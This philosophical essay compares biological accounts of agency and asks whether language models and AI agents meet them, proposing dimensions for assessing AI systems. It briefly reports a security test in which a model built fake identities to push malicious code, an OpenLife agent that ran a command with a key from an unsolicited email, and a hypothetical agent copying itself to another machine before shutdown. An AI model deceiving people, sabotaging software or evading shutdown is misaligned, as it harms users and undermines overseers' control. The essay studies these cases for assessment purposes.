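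Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that statements about cognition are claims about which methods work on a system. This does not fully answer Figdor, because the same method may work on two systems that share no trait.

A better reply is that not every useful category in biology is a character. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) compares basic agency to camouflage, which many lineages have evolved independently. Biologists can compare how well a moth and a flatfish are hidden, but they cannot infer from this that the two use the same mechanism, or that one is an earlier stage of the other. If agency is like camouflage, biologists can rank organisms by it without assuming that the ranking reflects the course of evolution. Figdor seems to leave room for this. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (Figdor, 2024) distinguishes three schemes, based on human beings, cybernetics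 and evolutionary biology, and holds that each supports valid research.

### Burge's primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge sets a standard for agency that requires more than self-regulation but less than belief. In what Burge calls primitive agency, the whole organism acts, and the action comes from its "central behavioural capacities". This excludes digestion and growth but includes the coordinated swimming of *Paramecium*. Burge's standard for perception is stricter, so an organism can act without perceiving anything. A perceptual state must represent the world accurately or inaccurately, which is not the same as helping or harming the organism's chances of survival. Burge tentatively suggests that perception extends as far as spiders and their relatives.

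Pollon argues that Burge's account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. It is hard to tell which capacities are central, and Pollon examines attempts to tie them to a physical part of the organism. If the part is the cell nucleus, bacteria cannot act because they have no nucleus. If it is the central nervous system, *Paramecium* cannot act either. If central capacities are not tied to any particular part, a defender can always call a capacity central when its results look like action and peripheral when they do not.

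In Pollon's own account, basic agency is movement towards the best overall place in the surroundings, given several features that matter to the organism and may conflict. For example, an alga might need light but avoid places that are too bright or too warm. Experimenters can test for this by varying two features at once and seeing whether the organism settles on a compromise. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify because it responds to only one quantity and does not move from place to place. Rooted plants also seem not to qualify, which fits the philosopher Patricia Churchland's remark, which Ortin quotes, that "If you root yourself in the ground, you can afford to be stupid." Pollon's account is easier to test than Burge's, but it requires movement from place to place, and someone interested in how plants regulate their growth has little reason to accept that requirement.

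### Representations that can be wrong

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to Adams by citing the two-headed flatworms. They regard the worms' altered voltage pattern as a stored representation of a correct body, and they hold that tissues can misread this representation.

The pattern does seem to be about something that does not yet exist, but it is less clear that it could be false. It works like an instruction to build two heads. Cells can carry out an instruction badly, but that does not make the instruction false, just as a wish is not false when it goes unfulfilled. The flatworm is therefore better evidence for something like a goal than for something like a belief. Goals may matter more for agency, but the experiment does not show that the pattern presents the head in one way rather than another, which Adams requires.

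Sims offers a better candidate for error, involving a wild yeast that prefers glucose but can also feed on another sugar, galactose. When glucose starts to fall, the yeast begins making the machinery it needs to use galactose, up to 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. This uses resources while glucose remains, but it prepares the yeast for when the glucose is gone. If glucose dips only briefly in an environment rich in it, the yeast has prepared for a shortage that never comes. Sims counts this as an inaccurate representation of the future.

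Adams could say that the yeast's internal state means only that glucose is falling, which is true even during a brief dip. Sims would answer that the state is about the coming shortage because past shortages explain why yeast responds to the fall. Like Millikan's account of function, this answer appeals to selection history, so it has the same difficulty with a cell built from scratch, which has none.

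### Usefulness as the test

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose to settle disputes over words such as "memory" by asking whether applying them to a new kind of system leads to discoveries that conventional terms would not have produced. They also doubt that a sharp line separates cognition from simpler processes. They quote the biologist Lars Chittka, who points out that the circuits behind simple associative learning can also support rule learning. Where the line is this blurred, they prefer flexible definitions.

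This test can exclude cases, since biologists might apply the word "memory" to some tissue and learn nothing from it. But a way of speaking can be useful without being literally true, as when biologists treat a gene as an agent. Usefulness is a good reason to keep using a term in research, but it does not by itself show that a system is an agent. Bourrat and Barron warn against both "teleophilia", the habit of finding goals in everything, and the irrational fear of goals that Levin and Dennett call "teleophobia".

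### A scale with a zero point

A graded concept can exclude cases if it has a zero point, for cases with none of the property, and a rule for ranking everything above zero. Sims's account of cognition has both. A response scores zero if it only corrects a present disturbance or serves no need of the system's. Above zero, the rank depends on how far ahead the system prepares. In the comparison below, the first scale counts any self-regulation and, for the sake of argument, treats a thermostat as regulating itself.

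| Case | Any self-regulation | Preparing for its own future needs |
|---|---|---|
| A moon slowing down as it nears the far point of its orbit | None | None, because it has no needs |
| A thermostat that starts the heating an hour before people get up | Some | None, because the need is theirs |
| A person shivering | Some | None, because the response is to present cold |
| Yeast preparing to use galactose | Some | Up to 3.8 hours |
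| A farmer sowing in spring for an autumn harvest | Some | About six months |

The first scale does not distinguish between four of the five cases. The second excludes three and ranks the farmer above the yeast, with the farmer's reach more than a thousand times as long. It excludes particular responses rather than whole organisms, so a person can score zero for shivering and high for planning a garden.

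The ranking rule is less convincing than the zero point. Someone catching a ball looks only a few seconds ahead, so we have to compare the longest preparations each organism can make. Even then, an oak that forms buds in summer for the following spring may rank above the farmer. Sims accepts that reach is only one measure of how complex a representation is, and that others, such as whether its parts can be recombined, matter too. We could revise the ranking to include these without counting the thermostat as an agent again.

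### What different accounts place at zero

| Account | What has no agency, or does not qualify | A simple case that qualifies | Rule for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and McShea | Anything with no internal guidance | A hurricane | Depth of nesting, as a rough guide |
| Chis-Ciure and Levin (intelligence) | Anything no better than a random search | An amoeba following a chemical | Search efficiency |
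| Bourrat and Barron (candidates for goals) | Anything that can persist and reproduce only in a fixed place within something larger | Some mobile stretches of DNA | None |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Anything that lacks one of the three conditions | A bacterium steered by its metabolism | None, though norms can be stronger or weaker |
| Sims (cognition) | Purely reactive regulation | Yeast preparing for a shortage | How far ahead it prepares |
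| Burge | Processes that are not the whole organism's behaviour | A swimming *Paramecium* | None |
| Adlam and colleagues | Anything that cannot model and compare its options | A person choosing how to travel | None |

Even an account with a definite threshold can count surprising things as agents. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in a genome. Some pass Bourrat and Barron's relocation test because they encode the proteins they need for copying, so they can persist and multiply within a cell wherever they land. Others depend on proteins encoded by their neighbours and pass only when those proteins are present. A measure of search efficiency, like one of persistence, gives a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl a score above zero unless we treat gravity as a constraint.

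Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set the highest threshold in the table. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to predict the results of its possible actions, and be able to choose the best one reliably. *E. coli* does not do this. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. If there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth +5, then walking is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person takes the bus if its expected value is higher than −3.

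Adlam and colleagues contrast this with Levin's suggestion that even a memory could be an agent, because a traumatic memory can keep itself going despite a person's efforts to suppress it. They do not claim that their concept is the only correct one. They chose it because they wanted to know what deliberation requires physically. Someone studying how organisms first came to regulate their surroundings would have good reason to set a lower threshold. Neither choice is arbitrary, but people who choose differently do not necessarily disagree about any organism.

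### A little agency or a small chance of it

The claim that yeast has a little agency differs from the claim that there is a small chance that yeast is an agent. The first is like a glass that is one-tenth full, and the second is like a covered glass that has a one in ten chance of being full. Lifting the cover would settle whether the second glass is full, but the first would still be one-tenth full however closely we looked.

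When evidence is weak, we need to distinguish how much of a capacity an organism has from how confident we are that it has it. We cannot be confident that the conditioned amoebae linked the peptide with the electric field, because a control experiment is missing, but this does not mean that amoebae are partly able to make associations. Running the control should make us more or less confident that they made the link, whereas further study of the yeast might find the same few hours of preparation. We can also be unsure whether an organism has a limited capacity. If there is an even chance that slime moulds prepare an hour ahead for dry air, we should not say that they prepare half an hour ahead.

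The threshold for agency may also be vague. We might know everything relevant about an organism and still have no answer to whether it meets the threshold, because the defining words are imprecise. For example, "the whole organism" is hard to apply to a slime mould that has just fused with another. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that definitions of agency do harm when people use them to sort things into agents and non-agents, because agency is not all-or-none. Vagueness would explain why such sorting fails in borderline cases, but it would not show that a dog has more agency than a beetle if both are well above the threshold.

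Gradual evolution does not show that agency comes in degrees. Oest describes a dispute in which Erik Myin and Jasper van den Herik argue that a new capacity can differ in kind from earlier ones even if no step in its development was an unexplained jump. Water, for example, warms gradually until it boils. If agency arose similarly, bacteria could have many of the abilities that led to it without having any agency.

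## Whether AI systems meet the three conditions

Like bacteria, AI systems might not be agents despite what they can do. They can plan, use tools and hold a conversation, but agency may require a kind of organisation that these abilities do not supply. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models are not agents, using the three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in 2009.

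A language model is a program that predicts text. Engineers train it by giving it the beginning of a passage, comparing its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Further training shapes how it answers people, and after that the weights usually stay fixed. When someone gives the model a text, called a prompt, it adds a word, then uses the longer text as input to add the next. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a task.

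Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model does not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meets interactional asymmetry. To judge this conclusion, we first need to know what they assessed.

### Which individual to assess

Barandiaran and Almendros admit that it is hard to say what "the system" is. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* accepts that an observer has to choose a boundary and concludes that a system's agency depends on that choice. The individuality condition is meant to avoid this dependence by requiring the system's own activity to set the boundary. So for each candidate we can ask what maintains it.

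A model's weights are a file that does nothing until someone runs it, and running it leaves it unchanged. A company can also run many copies at once, so the weights are more like a genome than an organism.

A single running instance, such as one conversation, is a better candidate. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count the instance among the three strongest candidates for what could be a mind in a language model. When the model produces a word, it draws on information it computed for earlier words, which gives the instance something like psychological continuity. Their other two candidates involve personas, the characters a model can take on. One is the part of an instance in which a persona is active, and the other is the same persona across all of a model's instances.

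Researchers look for the internal basis of a persona by comparing a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it shows the opposite. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that finding what controls a trait does not show where one mind ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin also regard the evidence as preliminary. In any case, psychological continuity is different from self-maintenance. Each word in a conversation shapes the next, but if everyone stops typing, the conversation stays as it is and can be resumed later.

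An AI agent with tools and a memory has more influence over its own future, because it can write notes that it will read later. On Beckmann and Butlin's account, replacing the underlying model ends the instance, even if the user sees one unbroken conversation. But the agent continues if we identify it by its notes and tools.

The company's service is the largest candidate, and it comes closest to maintaining itself, because users' fees pay for electricity, repairs and the next model. Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the law treats corporations as agents. Philosophers disagree about whether a corporation acts in its own right or its actions always originate in its members. But if the service qualifies, it does so largely because it includes people who maintain themselves, as Tomczyk argued about other groups.

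Widening the boundary therefore strengthens the case for individuality but makes the individual less of an AI system. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* disputes the assumption that agency is purely a property of individuals, and the service fits that view best. The AI agent with tools and memory is the strongest candidate without people among its parts, so it is the fairest one to test.

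### The verdict, condition by condition

Individuality requires processes that keep one another going, as the membrane, lipids and catalysts do in a simple cell. A language model produces text, which does not maintain the machines it runs on. People build, power and repair those machines. An AI agent may fix a bug in its own program, but the machines would keep running if it did not. Engineers can also stop the agent, store its state and restart it a year later. Being able to pause does not rule a system out, since bacterial spores can lie dormant for years. But an active AI agent does not have to keep rebuilding itself, as an active bacterium does.

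As for normativity, a language model's standard is its loss function, the formula that measured its errors during training. Barandiaran and Almendros object that this standard is wholly external to the model's operation. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but does not notice them unprompted.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses are its own. A control system, such as a thermostat, registers how far it currently is from its target. A system trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) can judge an action by its later results. Rafiee and Sutton think a language model can do neither without an outside signal, and that people choose the standard in all three cases.

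Their claim about where the standards come from still holds, but their claim about self-evaluation no longer fits AI agents, which can run the code they write and see whether it works.

On interactional asymmetry, Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to something that rolls downhill after a prompt pushes it. But each word the model adds changes the slope ahead, and they accept that this lets a well-designed AI agent partly avoid being merely reactive. An outside trigger cannot be the main problem, because people respond to triggers too. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) points out that a whisper carrying about a billionth of a joule can send millions of people to another country.

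The 2009 definition requires a system to change the terms of its interaction with its environment. An AI agent that installs a tool, rewrites its standing instructions or decides when it will next wake up does this. But these changes lack the link to self-maintenance that the definition also requires.

Barandiaran and Almendros call the language model an "interlocutor automaton" instead of an agent. It is an automaton because it carries out operations without human help but does not define its own identity or norms. It is an interlocutor because it can hold a conversation and because it mediates between people and the mass of writing it learned from. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts this classification and applies it to conversation. On its enactive account, social interaction requires two self-maintaining participants, so a model can sustain the structure of a conversation without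 being a participant in that sense.

### Which reasons have aged

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's reasons concern what AI systems could do between 2023 and 2025. For example, they warn that uncaught errors accumulate, so someone following a recipe that is 98 per cent right could still put eggshells in the cake. If each step of a task has a 98 per cent chance of going right, a 35-step task goes entirely right only about half the time.

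| Reason for denying agency | What it depends on | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use leaves no trace in the model | Limits of the time | True of fixed weights, but not of AI agents with lasting memory |
| It acts only when prompted | Limits of the time | Not true of AI agents that wake on a schedule they can change |
| Errors ruin long tasks | Limits of the time | Much weaker, since AI agents can recover from many errors |
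| It does not notice its mistakes | Limits of the time | Much weaker, since AI agents can test their own work |
| People maintain everything it runs on | Organisation | Still true |
| Its standards come from outside | Organisation | Still true |
| It does not run down if it does nothing | Organisation | Still true, unless people build in a limit |

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes AI agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. It explains that researchers track the progress of AI systems by their time horizon, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which a system still succeeds about half the time. It also notes that the time horizon measures agency from behaviour, without defining a goal or a belief. A longer time horizon therefore answers the objection about long tasks but does not change the last three rows of the table.

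### Six AI agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to change those last three rows. They ran six AI agents for about twelve weeks with internet access, lasting memories and no assigned task. Each use of the underlying language model drew on a budget, and an agent whose budget ran out would count as dead. The researchers designed this "metabolism" to give the agents a stake in continuing, and used the 2009 conditions to say what such an agent would need.

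The agents produced about 10,500 messages and 70,000 turns of model output, and wrote essays, music and a game. But none earned enough to support itself before the starting balance of 600 dollars ran out, so the researchers introduced an allowance of 15 dollars a day. On day 85 a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays for 5 dollars.

When the agents failed to meet the budget, the researchers changed the rule, so the budget looks more like the researchers' standard than the agents' own. The need is partly real, because someone has to pay for computing. But the agents' work did not pay for it, and people created the agents' accounts and repaired their failures. Masumori and colleagues accept that the agents do not sustain themselves, and they do not claim that the agents produce themselves.

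The evidence on interactional asymmetry is more favourable, but it is hard to interpret. The share of messages the agents sent on their own initiative rose steeply during the run, after the researchers changed the prompts to remove an instruction against having independent goals and to tell the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers also counted a message as self-initiated if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, which could include messages an agent sent because a timer had woken it.

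The agents' independent writing also became easier to tell apart, which Masumori and colleagues treat as a sign of individuation. However, being easy to tell apart is not individuality in the 2009 sense, because printed books can also be told apart but do not maintain themselves.

Behaviour that favours a model's own continuation would show that continuing serves something the model is pursuing. Training, instructions or an assigned task could produce the same behaviour, so it would not show that the norm behind it is the model's own.

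### Jaeger on setting problems

Jaeger argues that only a system that makes itself can set its own goals, so algorithms never will, however well they perform. An algorithm works on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, data and objective, even if the objective is as broad as finding patterns in text. Jaeger also points to embodiment. An organism has no division between software and hardware, whereas engineers keep the two separate so that a program can run on many machines.

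Jaeger's third difference is that organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, so they first have to work out what problem they face. An algorithm operates in a small world of well-defined data, where someone else has already set the problem.

Part of this is a claim about ability, which we can check. Fourie describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. The model worked out these steps itself, although people had set its goal.

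The OpenLife agents also encountered misleading information. One accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. Afterwards the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact, which was a clumsy way of coping with an ambiguous world.

Masumori and colleagues also observed that language models were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding the problems they needed to solve to keep themselves going, which is closer to what Jaeger would expect. But this difference in skill may shrink, so it only weakly supports a claim about what algorithms can never do.

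Jaeger's claim about goals is harder to test. A bacterium does not choose to need sugar, so "setting its own goals" has to mean that its goals arise from the way it maintains itself. On that reading, better AI does not affect the argument, but the argument adds little to the individuality condition and gives no new reason to believe that agency requires self-production.

### Goals learned from reward

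In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin instead looks for goals in a system's history. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's view that action requires learning. On this view, when a bird has learned to eat red pellets, its eating counts as action because it has learned to respond to an internal state that indicates red pellets. Butlin objects that an image classifier would also count as acting, because it learns to answer "panda" when an internal state indicates a panda, yet it does not seem to pursue anything.

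Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to how a system's outputs help it do well later. Reinforcement learning can do this by estimating the value, Q, of each action in each situation and correcting the estimate by an error:

Error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that in a game a key opens a door to treasure worth 10 points, but picking up the key scores nothing. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it takes the treasure, the error is 10, so the estimated value of taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimated value of picking up the key rises to 2.25. The program learns to pick up the key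 because doing so leads to the treasure.

Butlin holds that a system with this kind of history has a goal, and that its actions can succeed or fail at achieving it. The system remains an agent after engineers stop training it, because its past learning still explains what it does. Butlin compares the way learning gives a system a goal to the way natural selection gives a heart its function, except that a goal belongs to a whole system that interacts with its environment.

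Language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents on this account, because their predictions during training don't affect the text they are given next. Many newer models have had further training. Barandiaran and Almendros describe methods that reward a model for whole chains of reasoning, in which each step becomes part of the input for the next. Training of this kind seems to meet Butlin's condition.

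In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate reasoning that a larger one has written. Butlin denies that a system trained only to copy an agent's behaviour is an agent. On this view, the larger model could be an agent and the smaller one not, even if they behaved alike. This follows from defining agency by a system's history, but it makes the concept less useful for predicting what the system will do.

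Butlin's other work is more cautious about AI agents and more favorable to reinforcement learning. According to a summary on PhilPeople, a website that lists philosophers' work, it is not obvious that AI agents built on language models are agents, since they choose what to do by querying the model. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a reinforcement learner that uses a model of its environment to look ahead can even act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

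Rafiee and Sutton would object that people write the reward function, so the standard is still external. Butlin could reply that animals did not choose what they find rewarding either. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent must invent its own goals, but it does not satisfy Barandiaran and Almendros, because an animal's rewards mostly help keep it alive, while the points in a game do nothing for the program.

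### Accounts that do not require self-production

Functionalists define agency by what a system's internal states do, whatever the system is made of. For example, someone who reads that it will rain and knows that umbrellas keep people dry decides to take an umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models can make this kind of inference and that functionalists can comfortably call them agents. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent in functionalist terms, as a system that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and artificial systems can qualify. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) similarly treats planning, memory and learning as capacities that make agency in AI more likely.

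Barandiaran and Almendros reply that not every output is an action, just as reaching for a bicycle is different from being blown towards it. This objection counts against theories that treat anything a system does as an action, but not against a definition that requires a system to model its options, because being blown by the wind involves no such model.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also drop the requirements of life and consciousness but keep a threshold. John Symons and Syed Abumusab had argued that thresholds hinder our understanding of language models and that we should study degrees of agency instead. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil answer that the trouble lies in thresholds modelled on human beings, which exclude most animals too. They want to keep a sharp distinction because we trust agents in ways that we do not trust systems with a few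 agent-like qualities.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that an agent's actions depend on its past, its repertoire and its environment, and change all three. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking other things. In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. They thought that adding individual memories and tools might change this, and AI agents like those in OpenLife now have both.

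The accounts also disagree about bacteria:

| Account | Bacterium steered by its metabolism | Game-playing program trained on rewards | AI agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Butlin | Apparently not, since its steering is not learned | Agent | Depends on its training |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Not an agent, since its responses depend on its kind and not its own past | Not an agent, since people set its goal | Not yet in 2024, but possible |

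The disagreement arises mostly because the accounts are meant to answer different questions. The 2009 conditions identify systems for which things can go well or badly because of what the systems are. The other two accounts identify systems whose own learning or past explains what they do. AI agents can carry out complex projects without meeting the first two of the 2009 conditions. This is good evidence that a system can pursue a goal competently without self-production, but not that success matters to the AI agent in the way food matters to a cell.

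### What would qualify

The 2009 conditions do not exclude systems made by people, so a bacterium built from scratch in a laboratory could qualify. A robot is a harder case, because it is unclear what it would have to maintain. Rafiee and Sutton suggest battery charge, hardware or learned competence. A robot that finds its own charger needs charge to move and needs to move to recharge, which is a small loop of the right kind. But a flat battery does not destroy the robot, and charging does not repair its motors. A robot that also replaced its worn parts would come closer to meeting the conditions. Learned competence could also form a loop if the robot's skills faded without practice and it needed those skills to keep practising.

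That last possibility resembles the habits that Egbert and Barandiaran simulated, which lasted only as long as the robot kept repeating them. Barandiaran and Almendros think human identity is partly a network of such habits, so an AI system could in principle qualify through its behaviour, without a metabolism.

The first OpenLife agent shows how this might work. It chose a name and rewrote its description of itself as a message to the next session. Each later session reads the description, and the agent can revise it. If the character in that description lasted only because successive sessions kept acting it out and writing it down, the character would be the candidate for individuality, and the language model would be part of its surroundings.

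Researchers could test this by running copies of the agent and preventing some from renewing their descriptions while old entries faded. If the character survived only in the copies that kept renewing their descriptions, its survival would depend on its own activity. Researchers would also have to run the same model with no description, because a character that appeared anyway would come from the model's training.

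## Biological criteria as dimensions for assessing AI systems

An AI agent can fail the three conditions proposed in 2009 and still finish a long project, spend its owner's money or break into a website. Knowing that it is not an agent in the biological sense therefore does little to help someone decide how closely to supervise it. The individual criteria in the biological accounts may be more useful, because a system can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and an assessor can try to measure them separately.

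### Six dimensions and what one would observe

| Dimension | What an assessor would observe | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | Which of the parts it needs the system replaces or repairs by itself | Share of parts, weighted by importance |
| Initiative | How many of its exchanges with its surroundings begin without an outside trigger | Percentage over a stated period |
| Source of standards | Who or what can change the standard by which the system corrects itself | A category, not a number |
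| Persistence and plasticity | Whether it returns to its course after a disturbance and reaches the goal from new starting points | Lee and McShea's two scores |
| Reach of goals | How distant an outcome can be and still shape what the system does now | Metres and hours |
| Range of environments | In how many settings it still works | Share of a sample chosen beforehand |

To measure self-maintenance, an assessor would list what the system needs, disable each item in turn, and see which ones it restores without help. A bacterium rebuilds its damaged proteins. An AI agent may restore a deleted file, but it cannot replace a failed memory chip.

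To assess initiative, the assessor would hold the surroundings constant and watch whether the system still acts. *E. coli* keeps tumbling in water with no gradient, whereas a chat-only language model does nothing until someone sends it text. If a timer wakes an AI agent at eight every morning, it seems fair to credit the initiative to whoever chose the time, whether that was the agent or its owner.

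An assessor can investigate the source of a system's standards by finding out whose intervention changes them, although the source can't be reduced to a number. Turning the dial changes the temperature a thermostat holds, and new instructions change what an AI agent tries to do. A bacterium, however, needs food regardless of anyone's instructions.

The proposed test of whether squirrels bury nuts for the winter can be adapted to measure how far ahead an AI agent's goals extend. Some copies of an agent could work for several weeks on software in which careless code causes problems two weeks later, and others on software in which it never does. If the two groups then differed in how carefully they did the same new job, that would be evidence that outcomes two weeks away affect how they work.

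### The metrics offered in reply to DiFrisco and Gawne

DiFrisco and Gawne complained that biologists cannot test claims about agency by experiment. López-Díaz and Gershenson reply with six metrics and a procedure for testing whether a system maintains its own organisation. Researchers state what they want to explain and where the system's boundary might be, map which structures produce or repair which others, disturb them one by one, and check whether the system restores them. They then repeat the analysis with other boundaries and time scales, because a result that holds for only one choice of boundary and time scale is weak.

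Their semantic closure index is the closest of the six to self-maintenance. It concerns interpreters, meaning structures that connect a signal to a consequence, as a receptor does. Each interpreter has a weight for its importance:

SCI = weight of the working interpreters the system itself maintains / weight of all its interpreters

Suppose an AI agent depends on its model, on the program that runs its tool calls, and on notes it wrote on how to read certain messages, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the agent maintains only the notes, its index is 0.2. But the notes last only as long as somebody keeps the storage running, and an assessor who counts this as outside maintenance will get 0. López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest reporting the evidence for each part separately, which would at least show where two assessors disagree.

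Two of the other metrics relate directly to agency. One measures how well a system's sensing predicts its later actions and how well its actions predict its later sensing. The other, anticipatory modulation, measures both how much some internal variable improves predictions of the system's future viability and how much worse the system copes when an experimenter disrupts that variable. The remaining three measure how often a system acquires new ways of sensing and acting, whether it keeps producing novelty beyond any fixed repertoire, and how much skill it gains for the resources it uses.

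López-Díaz and Gershenson decline to combine these into one agency score because a system can do well on any one of them for the wrong reasons. An unstable system, for example, may seem to keep gaining new possibilities while it is breaking down.

López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest an experiment on the slime mould *Physarum* that shows how the metrics could be used to answer DiFrisco and Gawne. Researchers would disrupt the calcium rhythms inside the organism but leave the gradients around it alone. If the slime mould then stopped adapting, despite having the same outside information, the rhythms would help guide its behaviour. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can remove an organism's agency and see what changes. DiFrisco and Gawne could still say that the experiment would identify a mechanism, to which "agency" adds only a name. López-Díaz and Gershenson have stated what scores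 they expect, but nobody has measured them yet.

The suite is harder to apply to AI. Five of the six metrics refer to viability, a system's capacity to continue existing, and it is unclear what this would be for an AI agent. It might mean that the program is running, that its budget is positive or that its users are satisfied. The assessor has to choose, and the choice affects the scores. OpenLife faced the same difficulty when it set its agents a budget and later changed the rule.

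### An illustrative profile

The entries below are rough judgements for illustration, except for the bacterium's persistence score, which Lee and McShea measured.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | Slime mould | Chat-only language model | Long-running AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | None | Nearly complete | Nearly complete | None | Close to none |
| Initiative | None | High | High | None | Low to high, depending on its set-up |
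| Source of standards | Maker and user | Its own upkeep | Its own upkeep | Training and instructions | Training and instructions, with subgoals it sets itself |
| Persistence and plasticity | High if the heater is strong enough | Persistence about 0.04 | Not scored, but reaches food by many routes | Low, since its work stops with each reply | High where it can check its results |
| Reach of goals | One room, minutes | Micrometres, seconds | Centimetres, perhaps an hour | One conversation | Wherever its tools reach, days or weeks |
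| Range of environments | One | Several | Several | Any subject, but only in text | Many kinds of software, few physical settings |

By Dung's rule, the AI agent ranks above the chat-only model because it does at least as well in every row, but neither the AI agent nor the bacterium ranks above the other. Adding the rows into a total score would require us to decide how many kinds of software count as much as the ability to rebuild a membrane.

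In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) make a similar case for profiles of AI systems in general. A ranking may put one model above another, while a profile can show that the higher-ranked model is more accurate but worse at estimating its own uncertainty. The profile is more useful to someone deciding when to check that model's answers.

### Three tests for each dimension

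A dimension is worth using if an assessor can measure it without first assuming whether the system is an agent, if it differs between AI systems, and if it is relevant to the harm they might do.

| Dimension | Measurable without assuming the answer? | Tells AI systems apart? | Bears on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | Mostly, once the boundary is stated | Hardly, since all are near zero | Only if it rises |
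| Initiative | Yes, with a rule for timers | Yes | Somewhat |
| Source of standards | Poorly | Only if it records which outsider supplied them | Yes, in that form |
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes for assigned goals, poorly for others | Yes | Strongly |
| Reach of goals | Partly | Probably | Yes |
| Range of environments | Yes, for the settings sampled | Yes | Yes |

Persistence is easier to score in an AI agent than in a bacterium, because the assessor usually knows the agent's task. The assessor can take away a tool halfway through, or start the agent from someone else's half-finished work, and count the steps that bring it closer to finishing the task. Persistence toward goals that nobody assigned is much harder to score, since the assessor first has to guess the goals.

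The source of a system's standards is the hardest dimension to assess. If an AI agent copies itself to another machine just before its owner shuts it down, it may do so because of its task or its training. An assessor could rule out the task as the reason by repeating the test with a different one that a shutdown would not affect, but the training would be harder to rule out.

Kagan and colleagues think behaviour is generally a poor guide to agency, because the best poker player can lose through bad luck and a system can imitate an agent without working like one. They would instead check whether a system meets their necessary condition for agency, which is that its own activity changes its rule for responding.

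They illustrate this in simulation by feeding a signal that rises and falls into three devices and plotting each device's output against its input. A simple thermostatic switch gives two straight lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, traces the same loop repeatedly, which shows memory under a fixed rule. A memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity traces a loop that drifts, because its rule is changing.

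An assessor could adapt this to language models by asking a system the same questions every week. A chat-only model that its developers don't update should keep giving the same distribution of answers in new conversations, while the answers of an AI agent that revises its own standing instructions may drift.

It would not show much about agency, however. An electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity passes, as Kagan and colleagues accept when they call the condition necessary but not sufficient. The lower classes are also hard to distinguish. Kagan and colleagues put on–off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The distinction may be justified, because many thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between those temperatures, whether the heating is on depends on what happened earlier,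 which is a form of memory.

Self-maintenance distinguishes organisms from machines but hardly distinguishes one machine from another. The same is true of much of what *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* finds missing in current AI. Organisms set their own goals, learn continually by exploring, rebuild themselves, and consist of cells that can also solve problems. In AI systems, developers mostly choose the training data, define the tasks and shape the rewards, and one central program runs on passive hardware.

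Pezzulo and Levin add that this is changing. Many systems now learn partly by acting and seeing the results, and engineers are beginning to automate the harness, the program around a model that organises its tools and the flow of information. AI systems could therefore begin to differ in continual learning well before they differ in self-maintenance.

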